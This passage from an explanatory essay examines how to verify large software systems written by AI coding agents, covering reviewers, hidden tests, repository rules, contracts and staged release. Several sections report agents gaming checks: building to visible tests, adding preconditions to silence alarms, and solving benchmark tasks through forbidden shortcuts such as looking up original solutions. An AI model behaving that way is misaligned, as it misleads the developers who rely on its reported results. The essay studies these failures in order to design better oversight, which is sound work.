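where η is an error that more computation can shrink. A prover who is right 80% of the time would thus earn only about 80% as much as one who is always right. The second bound holds even for unstable arguments, so the protocol may reject a sound but fragile system, but a prover can't profit on average by obfuscating a faulty one.

The amount of extra computing power depends on how finely the prover divides the claim, because the bound on the estimator's work includes a factor that grows exponentially with q, the number of subclaims per round.

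 This factor, 2 to the power 3q, is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

The proof also doesn't show whether training would produce such an estimator. Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct one by repeatedly correcting its probabilities against the true answers, which nobody has for a hard question. They treat the human judge's verdicts as correct and list systematic human error as an open problem. Their guarantees hold only on average over many debates, so the judge can still be wrong in any one of them. The main theorem in an earlier version contained an error, which the July 2026 revision fixed by changing the definition of stability. The work is theoretical and includes no experiments with language models.

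### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, doubts that people can divide most intellectual problems well. In a deliberately one-sided essay, he draws his evidence from ordinary office work. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve, and a lawyer knows contract law, but Wentworth expects the two to write a worse contract than a business owner who is also an expert in law. He expects the same of a product designer working with an engineer. Companies haven't found a general solution to this problem, though they would profit greatly from one.

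Wentworth accepts that factories and competitive markets divide work successfully, and he is more optimistic about mathematics. But an oversight scheme that depends on division has to divide every problem it is given, and it could fail because of a single important problem that can't be divided.

He also cites a 2018 experiment, described in *solving math problems by relay*, in which each player worked on a programming problem for ten minutes and then passed the code and notes to someone new to the problem. The groups solved some of the problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone. One participant sometimes spent a whole turn reading ten pages of notes, and made the most progress when the notes named a self-contained next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. One of the organizers drew no firm conclusion about dividing problems, because the choice of problems,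 the teams or the software could also have caused the difficulties.

Other researchers have replied that AI reviewers, unlike office workers, could all be copies of one model with the same goal, which would remove office politics. Wentworth answers that he saw plenty of coordination problems at startups of about 20 people who broadly shared a goal. Khatua and colleagues' results support him, because their paired agents had compatible goals and still solved fewer tasks than single agents.

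A second reply is that developers could work out a good procedure once and give it to every copy, whereas a company has to train each employee. Wentworth finds this more convincing but wants researchers to test it on people. Paliskara and colleagues' clinic simulation offers some support, because separate agents with better instructions outperformed a coordinator that lacked them.

Most of this evidence concerns solving problems. Reviewing may be easier to divide, because a reviewer starts with a finished system in which the components and many of their connections are already written down. But Ought's judges also had a finished argument to review, and they missed what it left out.

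### Reviewers with the builder's blind spots

AI agents could inspect all 4,950 pairs in parallel, so the 825 hours may no longer be an obstacle. The agents would still have to recognize faults, and experiments on agent-written software give mixed evidence on whether they do.

Researchers can calculate a detection rate only if they know how many faults there were. Sun and colleagues knew the total, and their agents identified 70% of the flaws in their own code. Those flaws were at known places, and a reviewer searching a whole repository for a conflict between two files would probably find a smaller share. Researchers can't calculate a rate for the Bun project because nobody knows how many faults its reviewing agents missed.

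Results are worse when the fault concerns the purpose of the whole system. In Srinivasan and colleagues' sepsis experiment, having the coding agents review each other's work did not reliably bring them up to the performance of a single agent.

Reviewers trained on the same kind of signal as the builders could make this worse. Suppose developers reward a reviewing model whenever a failing test confirms its complaint. The model will learn to look for faults that tests reveal, which a builder trained on tests has already learned to avoid.

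Suppose such a reviewer catches 90% of the faults that tests can reveal and 20% of the rest. If a builder's faults are split evenly between the two kinds, the reviewer catches 55% of them. Now suppose that after training on tests, 95% of the builder's remaining faults are of the kind that tests miss. The same reviewer catches only about 24% of the remaining faults. A reviewer's score on human-written code, or on an older model's code, can therefore greatly overstate the share of faults the reviewer would catch in a newer model's code.

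Adding reviewers helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If three reviewers each miss 30% of faults independently, 2.7% of faults will get past all three. If the reviewers are copies that always miss the same faults, 30% will still get past them.

In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, the agent's own tests missed a fault that researchers had planted. This is some direct evidence that a builder's omissions carry over into its own checks.

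Sun and colleagues' result is evidence in the other direction. When asked to look, the agents found 70% of the flaws they had written, so a model can catch as a reviewer what it missed as a builder. Much of the problem may then be what the model pays attention to, which a change of task can correct. The 30% they missed could be a blind spot or could just be hard for any reviewer to find.

Comparing reviewers would help show whether a reviewer misses faults between components because it shares the builder's training or because those faults are hard to find by reading. Researchers could plant the same faults between components in several systems, then give the systems to a copy of the builder and to an equally capable model with different training. If the copy missed mainly the kinds of fault the builder tends to leave, and the other model caught them, shared training would be the likely cause.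 If both missed the same faults, those faults would probably be hard for any reviewer to find by reading.

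## Checking the system as a whole

AI models are unreliable at judging finished code by reading it. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, ten models each judged 2,180 implementations, half of them wrong, and gave the right verdict 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People can instead run the complete system, or have a program check its code against rules and contracts, but both methods require someone to work out what the system should do.

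### Hidden end-to-end tests

An end-to-end test uses a complete, running system the way a customer would. For the invoice service, one test could log in, issue an invoice, refund part of it and check the balance, then log out and try to delete the invoice. The test writer needs a description of the intended behavior but doesn't have to read the code.

These tests can reveal faults in how parts interact, and slow responses if they measure time. A pass shows only that the system has not failed the tests so far, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calls one-sided evidence.

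The builder shouldn't see the tests, because Ma and colleagues found that agents tend to build what visible tests measure. Hidden tests also become less reliable with repeated use, even if the builder learns only whether each version passed. Suppose each faulty version has an independent 10% chance of passing a hidden suite. If the builder submits ten faulty versions, the chance that at least one passes is 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The company therefore has to limit the number of attempts or keep writing new tests.

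*BackendForge* (2026) let agents run the final hidden tests while they worked, but told them only whether the tests passed and, if not, the stage at which they failed. This raised the agents' success on those same tests, so the gain doesn't show how much the software improved in other respects. The agents still failed some tasks, and one submitted its work after a ninth failure although it could have continued.

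BOBA, which measured how much a short message from outside can help, gave agents 280 chains of 20 requests drawn from the histories of 140 Python projects. The agents built each request on the code left by the earlier ones. They completed 95% of requests taken one at a time, so if failures were independent, they would complete about 36% of whole chains without an error. In 39% of attempts, they got every request right on the first try and never broke an earlier test. This is close to the 36% expected, so accumulated errors are enough to explain the low success rate on whole chains. Agents repaired some mistakes later, and 51% of attempts ended with every hidden test passing.

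When the researchers told agents that verification had failed and allowed one repair after each failed request, the 51% rose to 59%. But the repairs also increased, by 3 to 9 percentage points, the share of chains in which a working feature broke. Occasional false alarms did little harm, since wrongly rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered completion by at most two points.

More detailed feedback helped more. One round of feedback that named the failing tests led to about as many repairs as three rounds of rejection without details. But the builder also learns from this feedback what the hidden tests measure, so the tests stop being useful sooner.

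BOBA took its hidden tests from the projects' own developers, and a new product has no such history. Even a large test suite omits sequences of steps that nobody thought to try, and it can't measure how easy the code will be to change next year.

### Rules for the whole repository

A team can turn a design rule into a program that checks the entire repository after every change. For the rule "every route requires a login unless the company has made it public", the program could work like this:

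1. Start a test copy of the invoice service and ask the web framework for its list of routes.
2. Remove the routes on a short, written list of public ones.
3. Call each remaining route without logging in.
4. Reject the change unless the service refuses every call.

The program would catch the tenth route in seconds and cover an eleventh without being edited. It would miss invoice deletions that don't go through a route, such as those made by a nightly script.

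Thinking of the rule is the harder part. *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) gives another example involving invoices. A route requires a login and returns whichever invoice the caller asks for. It obeys the login rule, but any customer can read another customer's invoices by changing the number in the address. The same code would be correct in an application where all users share their invoices, so no general-purpose tool can detect the error.

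Standard tools therefore miss most faults of this kind. The widely used analyzers CodeQL and Semgrep found none of the 30 real access-control flaws that Duarte and colleagues collected. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), nine free analysis tools, run with their default settings, together found 8 of 31 planted violations of projects' own rules.

Models can help propose the missing rules. ABSENTIA first lists an application's routes. For each one, a model infers what the route is supposed to guarantee and tries to construct a request that violates it. ABSENTIA found 19 of the 30 flaws, while an agent that used the same model without this procedure found 3. The applications had a median of 220 routes, and the unguided agent read only the parts it selected. Another model confirmed 51% of ABSENTIA's reports, so users may have to examine about two reports for each real flaw.

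A model can also accept a safeguard that only looks right. *Suspected Until Inspected* (Yang, Kang et al., 2026) describes a business application in which users can delete access tokens, the credentials that let other programs connect. Before deleting a token, the code checks whether the caller may delete tokens belonging to a given user. But it uses the caller's own identity instead of looking up the token's owner, so the check always passes. The model used in the paper found no flaw when it read this code.

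Their tool, FLINT, requires the model to write a certificate for each route. The certificate lists the stored data the route touches and the lines of code meant to protect that data. A separate program then traces where the values in those lines come from and accepts only the safeguards it can verify. FLINT flagged 85% of 69 vulnerable pieces of code (averaged across groups), compared with 47% for the same model without the verifier. It also found 112 previously unknown flaws in popular open-source applications. FLINT can still miss a flaw if the model omits an access to stored data from the certificate.

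Many projects list some of their design rules in instruction files for agents. *ContextCov* (2026) turns such rules into automatic checks. In the code editor VS Code, for example, general-purpose functions belong in the lowest layer, but an agent may put one next to the code that needs it. A program can detect this by mapping which files depend on which. Other rules are too vague to check this way. According to *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026), about half of the sentences stating an architectural rule could not be checked automatically, for instance because they named parts that matched no folder.

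### Contracts for every function

Contracts let a verifier check a large system one function at a time, but someone has to write them. Formal proofs have also required much labor. The verified file system FSCQ took several researchers about a year and a half, according to *FM-AGENT* (Ding, Wang and Chen, 2026). Agents can now write many of the proofs, as the Vero benchmark showed, but people supplied the specifications in that benchmark.

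FM-Agent has a language model write the contracts in ordinary English. It starts with the functions through which users enter the system and works down to the functions they call. It bases each contract largely on what the callers need, because a contract based only on a function's own code may treat a bug as intended behavior.

In Carlini's C compiler, for example, one function checks whether a word is a C keyword. To save time, it immediately rejects any word that doesn't start with one of 16 characters. It wrongly rejects the keyword "nullptr" because "n" isn't one of them. A contract based on the function alone made the 16 characters part of the requirement, while a contract based on the function's callers required it to recognize every keyword, which exposed the bug.

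A model then works through each function to check whether the code meets its contract. If the code seems to violate the contract, FM-Agent makes up to ten attempts to write an input for the whole system that triggers the fault, and it reports only the faults it can trigger.

Ding and colleagues ran FM-Agent on four systems that agents had written, each 11,000 to 143,000 lines long, and found 522 new bugs. The developers had tested three of the systems well and the fourth, an operating system, at least partly. For one system, they had also compared results with an established program and had several agents review the code. Of the 522 bugs, 339 were in the compiler. When the researchers instead derived contracts from the code and asked a model directly whether each function met its contract, they found only 57 bugs in the compiler.

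The analysis took about two days and 3.4 billion tokens, or roughly 12,000 tokens per line of code. FM-Agent can't show that a system is free of bugs, because a model may misjudge a function or write the wrong contract. It also doesn't handle programs whose parts run at the same time and can interfere with each other.

*Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a solver for the step where models are least reliable. In its system, BMC-Agent, agents propose contracts, which the system passes to a bounded model checker. The checker searches all possible inputs for one that violates a stated property, but only for a limited number of repetitions of each loop.

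In the main example, a function reads four bytes from a network message. An agent first proposes that the function needs only a valid starting address. The solver finds a counterexample, a message with fewer than four bytes left. The agent then checks the callers, finds that none passes such a short message, and adds "at least four readable bytes" to the precondition. The solver confirms that the function is safe under this condition, and every caller now has to meet it.

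An agent could make any alarm disappear by adding preconditions until they exclude the failing input. BMC-Agent therefore checks whether the known callers meet a new precondition before accepting it. In the operating system VibeOS, which Ding and colleagues had also examined, BMC-Agent's safeguards rejected 95 proposed contract changes in 611 rounds of revision.

Sun and colleagues ran both systems on VibeOS and read the source code to confirm the reports.

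| Result on VibeOS | FM-Agent | BMC-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Possible bugs | 120 | 43 |
| Confirmed bugs | 20 | 21 |
| Functions with a confirmed bug | 20 | 13 |
| Confirmed bugs in a documented contract or the order of steps | 6 | 0 |

FM-Agent raised many more false alarms in this comparison, which its competitors designed. The 120 were possible bugs, so this result doesn't mean most of the 522 are false. Ding and colleagues had reported 23 bugs in VibeOS, close to the 20 confirmed here.

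The solver was good at finding arithmetic and memory errors, but only FM-Agent found faults such as a sound driver that reports success after part of the playback has failed. Both methods found only four of the same faulty functions. If their findings were independent, this overlap would imply about 65 faulty functions in total (20 × 13 / 4), of which they found 29. The estimate is rough, because methods that look for different faults overlap less, but many bugs probably remain.

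BMC-Agent cost an estimated 15 cents per function. It also works on mature software, and by November 2026 Linux developers had accepted 14 fixes based on its findings. A clean result holds only within the chosen limits and for the properties the solver checked. The solver could prove that an invoice function never reads invalid memory without detecting that the function shows invoices to the wrong customer.

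### Separating the builder from the verifier

*Who Verifies the Builder?* proposes that the agent that writes the software should not supply the evidence for releasing it. It distinguishes four gaps between what people want and what the system does.

| Gap | Example in the invoice service | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Between people's wishes and the specification | Nobody has decided whether an administrator may read all invoices | People approve a list of guarantees in advance |
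| Between the specification and the program | The tenth route lacks the required login check | Independent tests |
| Between the visible tests and the specification | No visible test calls the route without logging in | Tests that the builder can't see |
| Between the assumed and the real conditions | A payment company sends the same confirmation twice | Monitoring after release |

Before anyone writes code, people approve a Verification Contract. For each requirement, it lists specific guarantees and the evidence needed to support them. One guarantee could be that no customer can obtain another's invoice, whether directly, through a search or in an export. The evidence could include tests that catch every fault deliberately planted in the access checks.

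A separate agent, the verifier, writes its first tests from the specification, then adds more after reading the code. When a test fails, the builder receives the sequence of requests that caused the failure, but not the test or a suggested fix. This gives the builder something specific to repair without revealing everything the tests cover. The final report lists what nobody verified, and a person decides whether to release the system.

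The study tested only part of this proposal, on three small services with 46 planted faults, and didn't produce Verification Contracts or final reports. The builder, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caught 85% of the faults with its own tests. A second copy working in a fresh context caught 95%, and GPT-5.5 in the same role caught 85%. A fresh context therefore helped more than different training, but the comparison involves only one pair of models, which may also differ in ability.

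A rule that rejected any program failing one of the independent verifier's tests would also have stopped a correct program in 14 of 15 runs. Without a bug in the software that ran the tests, the number would have been 8. All the builder's final programs were correct, so the study can't show how often such a rule would stop a faulty one.

The verifier often found ambiguities in the specification when it worked without the code. But neither it nor the builder ever raised the paper's example of an open question, which is whether an administrator may read all documents.

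### Designing for checking

A company can also require a design that is easier to check. If each of the 100 components in the larger invoice service may call at most five others, reviewers have to check at most 500 direct connections instead of 4,950 possible pairs. At ten minutes each, that takes about 83 hours instead of 825. The builder can also supply a contract for each connection.

Good defaults can prevent some faults altogether. If the service applies the login check to every route by default and programmers must mark the public ones, a route they forget to mark still requires a login. Reviewers then only have to read the list of public routes.

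*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a small OpenAI team applied such restrictions to a product with about a million lines of code, all written by agents. The code in each business area has six layers, and each layer may depend only on those before it. Each area accesses shared functions, such as logging in, through a single interface. Programs enforce these rules after every change, and their error messages include instructions for fixing violations.

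The team spent every Friday cleaning up poor code before it automated its standards. Lopopolo says companies usually postpone such strict architecture until they have hundreds of engineers, but that agents need it early. The account has no comparison group, and Lopopolo doesn't yet know whether the design will stay coherent over several years.

Restrictions can make a system slower and harder to extend. If a page that displays an invoice total may not read the database directly, each request has to pass through additional functions. A new feature may need a connection that the rules forbid, and someone has to redesign part of the system or allow an exception. If exceptions are easy to get, the rules soon protect very little.

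Older systems benefit least from automatic controls. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026) points out that these controls are hardest to build where teams need them most, in old code with unclear boundaries. A team may have to reorganize such code before writing any rules for it, and reorganizing it can introduce faults.

### Staged release

Some properties, such as speed with real customers' data, appear only in use. In a staged release, a company gives a new version to a few users, watches for problems, and either expands the release or goes back to the old version.

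Suppose the invoice service handles a million requests a day, and a new version fails on one request in 10,000. A full release would cause about 100 failures a day. Sending only 1% of requests to the new version would cause about one a day, with about a 63% chance of at least one on the first day. But the company still needs a way to recognize the failure, because when an outsider reads someone else's invoice, the service records a normal, successful request.

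Releasing a new version to only a few customers also doesn't always limit the harm. A version that serves 1% of customers could still let one outsider delete every invoice. The company may be able to restore the invoices from backups, but it can't take back private information that has leaked.

In November 2025, a flaw in OpenReview, a website that many conferences use for peer review, exposed the identities of authors and reviewers for more than 10,000 submissions. Duarte and colleagues report that people used the information to harass reviewers and offer them bribes. The organizers restored the earlier scores and assigned new people to oversee the submissions, but they couldn't make the reviewers anonymous again.

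Lopopolo's team merges changes with few mandatory checks because "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". That is reasonable for an internal product with hundreds of users, but not for a payment system or medical records. Mistakes can also become harder to correct over time. In BOBA, agents failed about twice as often when an earlier mistake was still in the code.

### When a check becomes a target

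Developers could also use these checks as rewards. *The Verification Horizon* argues that models will eventually exploit any fixed reward, because every check measures only part of what people want.

The same paper reports that better checks can still help a great deal. The Alibaba team filtered the training tasks and also monitored how the model reached its solutions. On three software benchmarks, the share of tasks solved through forbidden shortcuts, such as looking up the original solution, fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share solved legitimately rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. If these two shares cover all the solved tasks, the total fell from about 69% to 61%, so a company that looked only at the total would have thought the model had become worse.

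These controls mainly addressed cheating, which is easier to define than a good design. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, broader tests helped with a database but not with a compiler.

The objection and the reply can both be right. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 20% of a model's outputs pass the tests and fit the wider system, while 30% pass but don't fit. Training on the tests alone raises the share that fit to 40%. Suppose we then add a check that rejects 70% of the outputs that don't fit and none of those that do. Only 9% of the original outputs now pass without fitting, so training on the tests and the check together raises the share that fit to 69% (0.20/0.29). The software is much better, but the check can no longer find anything wrong with it, because the remaining 31% that don't fit are outputs it fails to reject.

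Developers therefore need other checks for deciding whether to release a system, and they have to keep those checks out of training. If they retrain the model whenever it fails one, that check gradually becomes a training signal, and they have to replace it.
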